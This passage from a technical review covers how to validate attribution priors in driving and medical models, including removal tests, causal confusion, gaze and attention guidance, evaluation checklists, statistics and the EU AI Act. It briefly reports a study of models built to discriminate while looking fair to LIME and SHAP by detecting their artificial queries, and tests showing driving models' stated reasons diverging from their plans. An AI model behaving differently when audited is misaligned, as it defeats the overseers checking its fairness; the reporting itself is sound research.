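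Gupta and colleagues used a planner that outputs waypoints, the positions the car should reach at successive moments. Their removal score for object i is

RSᵢ = Σₖ ‖wₖ − ŵₖⁱ‖²

where wₖ is the k-th waypoint in the original scene and ŵₖⁱ is the same waypoint after the removal of object i.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, with a billboard and a parked car at the roadside. The planner slows the car, so that after 1, 2 and 3 seconds it will be 8, 13 and 15 metres ahead. A tester removes the objects one at a time and compares the resulting plans with an attribution for the original plan.

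| Removed object | New waypoints (metres) | Removal score | Share of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10, 20, 30 | 4 + 49 + 225 = 278 | 60% |
| Billboard | 8, 14, 17 | 0 + 1 + 4 = 5 | 10% |
| Parked car | 8, 13, 15 | 0 | 30% |

The attribution ranks the pedestrian first, the parked car second and the billboard last, as most drivers would. It is right about the pedestrian, but it hides a faulty response to the billboard, which makes the self-driving car brake slightly harder. The attribution ranks the billboard below the parked car, even though removing the parked car has no effect.

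However, the zero for the parked car doesn't prove that the planner ignores it. To find out, the tester has to make the car pull out. If the planner brakes, the zero was harmless. If it carries on, the planner has a dangerous flaw that removing the car could not reveal.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) names these cases. An object is active if removing it from the previous two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. An inactive object is dormant if one realistic movement within half a second could make it active. All other objects are distractors. In the example, the pedestrian is active, the billboard is a distractor, and the parked car is dormant if someone is about to drive it away.

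These labels are domain ground truth because they describe how the recorded car should respond. A removal score measures how a particular planner responds. Labeling is also hard to automate. Chembu and colleagues used a language model to draw a graph of the causes in each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of 3,189 graphs, most often because the model had marked an irrelevant object as a cause.

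HOIST shows how far removal scores can differ from human judgement. Gupta and colleagues measured agreement with the drivers' labels using average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Ranking of objects | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Removal score alone | 0.47 |
| Attention weights of PlanT, another planner | 0.57 |
| Closeness to the car | 0.63 |
| Removal score plus imagined changes of speed and lane | 0.71 |

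Removal alone did poorly partly because the drivers also marked objects that might matter later. The combined method adds a check for whether vehicles' projected paths would come too close if one of them suddenly stopped, sped up or changed lanes. For pedestrians, it uses closeness alone. This check doesn't test how the planner would respond, so the additional agreement with the drivers makes the ranking more plausible but doesn't show that it describes the planner more faithfully.

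In one failure, removing a truck made the planner slow down when it should not have. This counts as an error if the aim is to match the drivers' labels, but it is a useful finding for someone testing the planner.

Removing one object at a time can miss objects that substitute for each other, such as two pedestrians stepping out side by side, so the tester should also remove groups. Deletion tests on images have the same problem. It matters most in dense traffic. *IDD-X* (2024) points out that several objects influence the car at once there, while most earlier data sets mark only one. Removal can also leave traces. When Gupta and colleagues deleted the laser measurements inside an object's box, a gap remained behind the object because the laser had never reached the ground there. A simulator can redraw the whole scene without such gaps, but its streets may look different from real ones.

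### More information, worse driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a well-known warning about shortcuts in driving. Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert's recorded actions. The paper describes a hypothetical model that can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light only comes on after the model has braked, so the model doesn't brake for a pedestrian. An otherwise identical model that cannot see the dashboard drives better despite having less information.

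De Haan and colleagues use the brake light only as an illustration. In their experiments, they added the previous action to the model's inputs in simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the model given the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored lower when it played.

In tests by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V, a model that also received the car's past positions fitted held-out recordings better than one that did not, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). But it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, so that difference alone would be weak evidence, but the model also did worse on the other two driving measures.

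*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studied the most common version of the problem, in which a model repeats its previous action. If a car waits at a red light for 20 seconds and is recorded at ten frames per second, a model that always repeats the last action is wrong in only one of about 200 frames, but it would never start moving if it drove the car.

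A mask or gaze map could discourage a model from using the dashboard light, but not from copying its last action, because the last action, like the overall contrast of an X-ray, has no location to exclude. De Haan and colleagues used interventions, instead of an expert's prior, to learn which inputs to keep. They trained one model to act on any subset of the inputs, then either let it drive with different subsets or asked an expert about situations where the subsets led to different actions.

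### Guided attention on simulated roads

Later experiments tested guidance in closed loop, where the model's own actions determine what it sees next. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, trained CIL++, a model that drives from three cameras, in the CARLA simulator. Their masks marked nearby vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders. A penalty pushed the attention in the model's last attention layer towards the mask:

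Ω = Σⱼ Mⱼ log(Mⱼ / Aⱼ)

Here Mⱼ is patch j's share of the mask and Aⱼ is its share of the attention. The actual formula includes small constants to prevent division by zero. The table gives results in new weather and in towns used for testing. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with deductions for collisions and other violations.

| Training data | Use of the masks | Successful routes | Driving score |
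|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hours | None | 41% | 60 |
| 14 hours | Extra input channel | 42% | 59 |
| 14 hours | Camera image multiplied by the mask | 66% | 77 |
| 14 hours | Attention penalty, noisy masks | 71% | 80 |
| 14 hours | Attention penalty | 79% | 86 |
| 55 hours | None | 70% | 36 |
| 55 hours | Attention penalty | 73% | 58 |

With 14 hours of data, the attention penalty almost doubled the success rate. Multiplying the image by the mask instead achieved about two thirds of that gain. This comparison is close to a matched-supervision control, but masking had the disadvantage of needing a second network to predict the masks while driving. With 55 hours, the success rates probably differ by only two drives out of 60, and most of the penalty's benefit came from fewer violations.

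Porres and colleagues did not train a network with random masks, and their three repetitions varied the traffic without retraining the networks. The results are good evidence that the guided networks drove better, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the content of the masks.

Like the penalties that favor filling a whole box, this one favors spreading attention evenly over everything in the mask. If a pedestrian steps into the road, a network that concentrates on the pedestrian receives a higher penalty than one that divides its attention equally between the pedestrian and an equal area of lane markings.

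In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used gaze instead of object masks. They recorded 71 minutes of people driving in CARLA and penalised the difference between the network's activation map and a map of where the driver looked. The gaze map for each frame also includes gaze from just before and after it, weighted less the further away it is in time, because drivers remember what they have seen and often look at things shortly before they matter.

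The guidance raised the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one network per method. The ten tasks they used were chosen because causal confusion seemed likely, so the gain in ordinary driving could be smaller.

Their Atari experiments are more informative about why gaze helps. They trained eight networks per method on each of 15 games, with and without an on-screen symbol showing the previous action. One of the methods, OREO, hides random objects during training and uses no gaze.

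| Average gain over plain imitation | Gaze guidance | OREO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Games with the misleading symbol | 27.1% | 11.3% |

Gaze outperformed random hiding only when there was a visible shortcut that players ignored. This suggests that the content of the gaze maps mattered, although a control with gaze from the wrong frames would test this more directly. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that shortcuts would not affect a network under two conditions, one of which is that shortcuts never influence the expert's gaze. They accept that this condition doesn't always hold, because experts get distracted.

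### Planners that state their reasons

Many recent planners are vision-language-action models, which write a comment on the scene before producing a path, such as that they are stopping for a pedestrian. The comment is a stated reason rather than an attribution, but like an attribution, it can be plausible without being faithful.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four of these models on recorded drives. They changed the meaning of a model's comment, for instance from passing on the left to passing on the right, and measured how far the planned path moved. They then subtracted the effect of paraphrasing the comment, since any new wording can move the path slightly.

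The largest effect was in Alpamayo-1.5, where the path shifted by an average of 0.64 metres, or 19% of the shift from blanking out the cameras. In AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the comment or replacing it with dots generally had a larger effect than changing its meaning. However, blanking out the cameras is a drastic comparison. The shift in Alpamayo-1.5 also reached 2.09 metres by the end of the path, which could be dangerous if it was sideways.

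Manalu and colleagues also erased the object cited as the reason in a model's comment. Encouragingly, the new comments no longer mentioned the object, but the new paths did not always match them.

Another test compared the stated direction with the side on which the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, about what a coin flip would give. Some of this difference may come from the kinds of movement the models described. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests turns, while Alpamayo-1.5 often described small movements around an obstacle. If the road bends right, a car can move slightly left in its lane and still end up to the right of where it started.

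Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models questions about what caused the car's behaviour. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on these questions and error in the planned path was −0.1. With 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the result rules out a very strong link but not a moderate one.

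They also described a change to the scene in text, such as the light turning red, and compared each model's new path with a reference path. Most models responded badly. But the camera images stayed the same, so a planner that relies on the images over the text may be responding correctly. The result is therefore weaker evidence of poor causal understanding than it may seem.

*FocusDrive* (2026) connects reasons and plans more closely. Its model marks the part of the image it is describing and uses the features of that region in the rest of its reasoning. A tester would still have to remove the described object to find out how much the planned path depends on it.

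### Recorded drives and closed-loop driving

Tests on recorded data compare a model's plan with what the human driver did, or check it for problems such as collisions over the next few seconds. The plan never affects the next image, so small errors cannot build up, and a model that copies its last action can score well. The GTA V results show that the ranking of two models can reverse once they drive.

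The tests by Manalu and colleagues and by Chembu and colleagues used recorded data, so they show what influences a plan but not how safely the car would drive. Reading patches along the planned path raised *GGDriver*'s score by 6.0 points on NAVSIM, a benchmark that also uses recorded drives. That gain alone doesn't show that the path is the right place to look, because the planner also receives more detail. A fair control reads the same number of patches at random locations with the same amount of computation, and *GGDriver* includes one.

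None of these studies shows that attribution agreement predicts closed-loop driving performance. Porres and colleagues improved both the maps and the driving, but their attention penalty trained the maps directly, so the result doesn't show that agreement predicts driving performance. They also report that CIL++ can drive perfectly while its maps remain far from readable, so a poor map does not imply poor driving. A proper test would take many networks trained without attention penalties, measure their agreement with human labels on recorded scenes, and check whether those with higher agreement drove better.

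### Road-vehicle standards

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise from inadequate design when nothing has broken, such as a car misinterpreting an unusual scene. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, calls for a safety argument supported by evidence, including evidence about the data and the tests.

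Neither standard sets a minimum score for attributions, but removal tests can contribute to the safety argument. If they show that a billboard makes the car brake, the developer has found a possible triggering condition and can test it with other billboards, speeds and weather.

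## What should a validation report contain?

The standards for road vehicles and the rules for medical devices and bank models leave developers to decide what counts as good evidence about an attribution. Developers could start from a general framework for evaluating explanations. These frameworks are useful for testing whether an attribution is faithful to the model, but much less useful for testing whether a prior is true, whether the model's behaviour follows it, and whether it makes the model better.

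### What the existing frameworks ask for

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining models. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable, and one in five tested the explanations on users. The review proposes evaluating twelve properties, including Correctness (fidelity), Coherence (plausibility), Continuity (similar inputs get similar explanations) and Compactness (the explanation is short).

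Work on priors needs to report Correctness and Coherence separately. Suppose a network relies on the hospital's token. A faithful map of the network might score 0.9 for Correctness and 0.2 for Coherence, while an unfaithful map scores 0.3 and 0.8. Both average 0.55, so a combined score would hide the difference in faithfulness that a developer needs to know about.

The twelve properties describe explanations, not models. Nauta and colleagues excluded work that uses explanations to investigate whether a model is right for the right reasons. That limit is sensible for a review of explanation methods, but it leaves out most of what someone wants to know about an attribution prior.

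*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the DFKI catalogue, sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. Eighteen groups measure fidelity directly, three measure it partly, and twelve measure plausibility. The group with the most references, 119, compares explanations with a ground truth. This group includes both artificial data and human annotations, so a developer who reports "ground-truth evaluation" still has to say which was used.

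Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore recommend comparing explanations with random or naive ones, and using several complementary metrics. They also warn that Goodhart's law applies to any metric that a method optimises. Nauta and colleagues, by contrast, saw great promise in building quality metrics into training. Both can be right if the developer uses different metrics for training and evaluation.

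The checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in July 2026 is the most practical of the frameworks. Its ten items cover:

- the model and the exact output that the attributions explain
- the features, including any grouping, and how the map was processed for display
- the baseline
- how the method represents a missing feature
- the path or sampling scheme
- the mathematical properties that the method satisfies
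- approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty
- a sanity check
- at least one measure of fidelity and one of stability
- known weaknesses that apply in this setting

With this information, another researcher could reproduce an attribution and understand what it means. However, the checklist has no items for where a prior came from, how control priors performed, or how the model behaves under a shift. It is also a proposal that no community has ratified.

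A completed checklist can still contain a misleading number. In a sample report for a credit model explained by SHAP, Sarpong and Commey give an infidelity of 0.012 under small random noise. Infidelity is

E[ ( Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

where I is a random change to the input and φ is the attribution. It measures how well the attribution predicts the change in output. Consider the model f = 2x at x = 3 with a baseline of 0, where the correct Shapley value is 6. If I is 0.1, the Shapley value predicts a change of 0.6, but the output changes by only 0.2, for a squared error of 0.16. The gradient, 2, predicts the change exactly. The Shapley value scores worse because it measures the contribution relative to the baseline, which small noise does not test. As Sarpong and Commey note, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a kind of smoothed gradient. For SHAP, a better test would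 reset features to their baseline values. The report should also give the score of a random attribution, since 0.012 means little by itself.

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO, 2025) is meant to describe approaches to explaining AI systems and give guidance on which ones suit the aims of different groups, such as companies, policymakers and users. It can help a developer decide whether an attribution map is the right kind of explanation, but choosing a suitable method does not show that its results are faithful.

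| Framework | What it asks for | Claim it helps to support | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | Evidence on several of twelve properties | The attribution is faithful | Whether the prior is true; the model's behaviour and performance |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | A selection from 41 groups of metrics | The attribution is faithful | The same, and thresholds for most metrics |
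| Sarpong and Commey | Ten items, including a sanity check and a fidelity metric | The attribution is faithful | Origin of the prior, control priors and shift tests |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | A method that suits the user's aim | None directly | Evidence about a particular prior or model |

### A sequence of tests

The following sequence fills these gaps by combining the frameworks with lessons from the experiments on priors. No standards body has adopted it.

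1. Document the prior and test it against data.
2. Check the attribution method on models with known answers.
3. Fix the penalty weight and the main outcome measure.
4. Train an unguided model, control priors and a matched-supervision control alongside the guided model.
5. Measure behaviour under a shortcut shift.
6. Score the attributions with a method that training did not use.
7. Repeat the comparison at an external site.
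8. Monitor the model after release.

The order saves work and prevents some mistakes. For example, if the prior is false, the developer finds out before training dozens of networks to conform to it.

### Before training

The report should state who supplied the prior, what they could see when they supplied it, how well they agreed, and which patients or conditions it covers. It should also state the prior as a prediction that could fail, such as "erasing the corners of the film should change the estimated probability by less than 0.02 in at least 95% of films." "The network should focus on the heart" is too vague, because almost any attribution map of a chest X-ray gives the heart some importance. The developer has to write down the prediction and test the prior before training, because a network trained to follow the prior cannot provide independent evidence that the prior is true.

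The developer can start testing the attribution method with the dry run described earlier, using a planted mark that resembles the suspected shortcut. Without this test, a map of the real network that shows no sign of the shortcut could mean either that the shortcut is absent or that the method cannot detect it.

Two randomisation checks from earlier research are also useful, and Sarpong and Commey include both in their checklist. The developer replaces the trained weights with random values in one check and retrains the network on shuffled labels in the other. The map should change substantially in both cases. If it stays much the same, it may reflect the edges in the picture more than anything the network has learned. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharp pictures, failed both checks. Passing them shows only that the map depends on the network and on what it learned,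 so a method can pass and still give a poor explanation.

Finding a planted mark also does not guarantee that a method will explain the real network faithfully. Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish tests of a method under special conditions from tests on the model and inputs in actual use. Only the second kind can evaluate the explanations people will rely on, so the developer should repeat a deletion test on the final model.

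Fixing the penalty weight in advance avoids the apparent gain that arises by chance when a developer picks the best of several results. Suppose a developer tries ten weights, none of which has any effect, and the measured AUC varies with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the ten measured AUCs will exceed the true value by about 0.046 on average. Several of the studies of priors used the test data or very similar data to choose their settings, so some of their gains probably include this error.

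The developer may not be able to name a good weight before seeing any results, but can still fix the rule for choosing it in advance. For example, the rule could select the largest weight that lowers accuracy by no more than one percentage point on a separate set of films. Those films should not contain the shortcut, and the final test should use other patients and, ideally, a different shift.

The main outcome also needs to be specific, such as the AUC at a new hospital or the share of cancers missed at a given threshold. With five outcomes and three attribution methods, a developer has 15 chances to find an improvement. The other outcomes are still worth reporting, as long as readers know which one the developer chose in advance.

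### Training the comparison models

The comparison models separate the effect of the prior's content from that of the attribution penalty only if all of them have the same data, architecture and amount of tuning. If the developer tries 20 settings for the guided model and only one for each control, the guided model has an unfair advantage even when every network trains for the same time.

Training a guided model, an unguided model, a model with a random prior and a matched-supervision control ten times each produces 40 networks. This is manageable for an X-ray classifier but may require far too much compute for a large driving model. A developer who can train only the guided and unguided models can still show that the guided one performs better, but should not claim that the domain knowledge was responsible.

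### How certain is a gain of 0.04?

In one of the X-ray tests with a reversed shortcut, ten guided networks had an average AUC of 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and ten unguided ones had an average of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference is 0.04, and its standard error is

√(0.03²/10 + 0.05²/10) ≈ 0.018

Welch's t-test is suitable because the two groups vary by different amounts. It gives about 15 degrees of freedom, for which a 95% interval extends 2.13 standard errors on either side. The interval is therefore 0.04 ± 0.039, or about 0.001 to 0.079, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the measured one.

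The corresponding p-value is about 0.047. The same study compared the unguided network with five ways of using masks. A simple correction for five comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.01, which this result would not meet. If the standard deviations stayed the same, about 35 runs of each network would reduce the margin to 0.02.

More runs would not show whether the result holds for other patients. A new random seed changes a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training films, but the test patients stay the same. With a thousand seeds, the developer would know the average gain on those patients very precisely but still not know how much it would differ for another group from the same hospital.

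Suppose the test set contained 100 patients with enlarged hearts and 100 without. For a single network with an AUC of 0.74, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.035 from the choice of patients alone. Two networks tested on the same patients share some of this error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between their AUCs is about 0.036. Combining this with the 0.018 from training gives about 0.040, which widens the interval to roughly −0.04 to 0.12, so the small gain that had looked real is now compatible with a loss.

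The developer can estimate this uncertainty without assuming a correlation by resampling patients from the test set with replacement thousands of times, keeping each patient's films together, and recalculating the difference each time. If 250 patients have four films each, and results for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 films contain about as much information as 400 films from different patients.

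Rare but serious errors often determine how large the test set has to be. In the skin-cancer experiment described earlier, one form of guidance increased the share of missed cancers from about 20% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that large at the usual 5% significance threshold, a developer would need about 290 cancers for each network. Testing both networks on the same cancers usually requires fewer. A developer whose test set had only 50 cancers could easily miss the problem, even if it also had thousands of harmless lesions.

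### Behaviour first, then attributions

The shift test comes before any scoring of attribution maps because, in several of the experiments, a map's overlap with a mask was a poor predictor of the model's behaviour. The report should give accuracy with the shortcut intact, removed and reversed. It should also give separate error rates for sick and healthy patients, because an average can hide missed cases.

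Attributions still help find shortcuts that the developer did not think to test for. The attribution method used for evaluation should be as independent as possible of the one used in the training penalty. If training penalised input gradients, for example, the developer might evaluate by hiding regions of the film.

When two methods disagree, the developer first has to rule out differences in setup and approximation error as the cause. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their baselines and treatment of missing features, and then measuring each method's approximation error against a calculation that uses more compute. If input gradients and occlusion still disagree, the penalty may have changed mainly the gradients, as seemed to happen in the clothing experiment.

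The report should also use more than one fidelity metric. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which a method that ranked first under one metric often ranked last under another. Trying several metrics and reporting only the most favourable one creates the same problem as picking the best of ten penalty weights.

Good scores from a perturbation-based method can hide misconduct. In another study that Sarpong and Commey describe, researchers trained models that discriminated against real people but appeared fair under LIME and SHAP. These methods query a model with artificial combinations of features, and the models had learned to behave differently on such inputs. An outside auditor should therefore test decisions on realistic cases rather than accept attributions as proof.

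### Other sites and changes after release

A constructed shift tests only the shortcuts that somebody knew about. Data from a new hospital differ in many ways at once, including some that nobody has noticed, so the external test can reveal a failure that the shift test missed. The developer should freeze the model and its decision threshold before the external test. Adjusting the threshold on local films may be good practice for the hospital, but the report should then give the results before and after the adjustment.

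Testing at one external hospital cannot show how much results vary between hospitals. Suppose the guided network gains 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04 at three hospitals and loses 0.03 at a fourth. The average gain is 0.03, with a 95% interval from about −0.035 to 0.095 if the four are a random sample of hospitals. If the differences between hospitals are real, adding more hospitals would narrow this interval, but adding thousands of patients at each hospital would barely change it. The developer should also investigate the fourth hospital, which may use a scanner or treat a group of patients that the prior does not fit.

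After release, a hospital may replace its scanners, change its markers or start to treat different patients. Monitoring accuracy alone can be slow because the correct diagnosis is often confirmed late. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, the hospital confirms 100 diagnoses a month, and an alarm sounds when measured accuracy is more than two standard errors below 90%. The alarm has only about a 40% chance of sounding in any one month. Pooling four months of data raises the chance to nearly 90%.

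The hospital can run some checks on a prior without knowing the diagnoses. It can erase the markers from 100 recent films each month and see whether the scores change, and it can compare the distribution of scores before and after it installs new equipment. These checks can give an early warning that the model has begun to react to something irrelevant. They cannot show that the prior is outdated, so the hospital still has to collect outcomes and periodically ask experts whether the prior still holds.

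### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main transparency duties on high-risk systems. Article 13 of the original text requires that organisations using such a system be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets human overseers interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available.

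Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. A refused borrower, for example, could use this right. The article does not mention feature attribution. A list of SHAP values alone might not satisfy it, because the organisation must also explain how it used the system's output.

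The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Under the European Commission's current timeline, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in the regulated products covered by Annex I. These dates are for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

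| System | Place in the Act | When Articles 13 and 14 apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model that assesses a person's creditworthiness | Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| X-ray classifier in a medical device that needs outside assessment | Annex I, Section A | From 2 August 2028 |
| Driving model in a type-approved car | Annex I, Section B | Not directly |

Annex III makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Medical devices remain under the high-risk rules, as Reed Smith confirms, but the Omnibus moved machinery out of them and into Section B. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that only the few provisions named in Article 2(2) apply to products in that section. Section B already included the laws on vehicle approval, so any equivalent duties for driving models would have to come through those laws.

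Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, but it applies only to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and the rules for classifying them are in a postponed section. A borrower therefore probably cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027, though a court could disagree.

None of these articles requires a provider to validate attributions, or to use them at all. A provider that supplies an attribution map to help doctors interpret a diagnosis would struggle to defend an unfaithful one under Articles 13 and 14, but the Act sets no test or minimum score for faithfulness. Its performance requirements fit the other parts of a validation report more closely. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, which a shift test can help to demonstrate. The technical documentation must also record key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and an attribution prior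 would presumably be one of those choices.

Future standards could be more specific. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the European standards for the Act are still to come, and that following them will create a presumption of conformity once the Official Journal lists them. Following ISO/IEC TS 6254 does not by itself create that presumption. Among the sector rules, US lending law comes closest to requiring validation because a lender's stated reasons must be accurate, but it also leaves lenders to decide how to check them.
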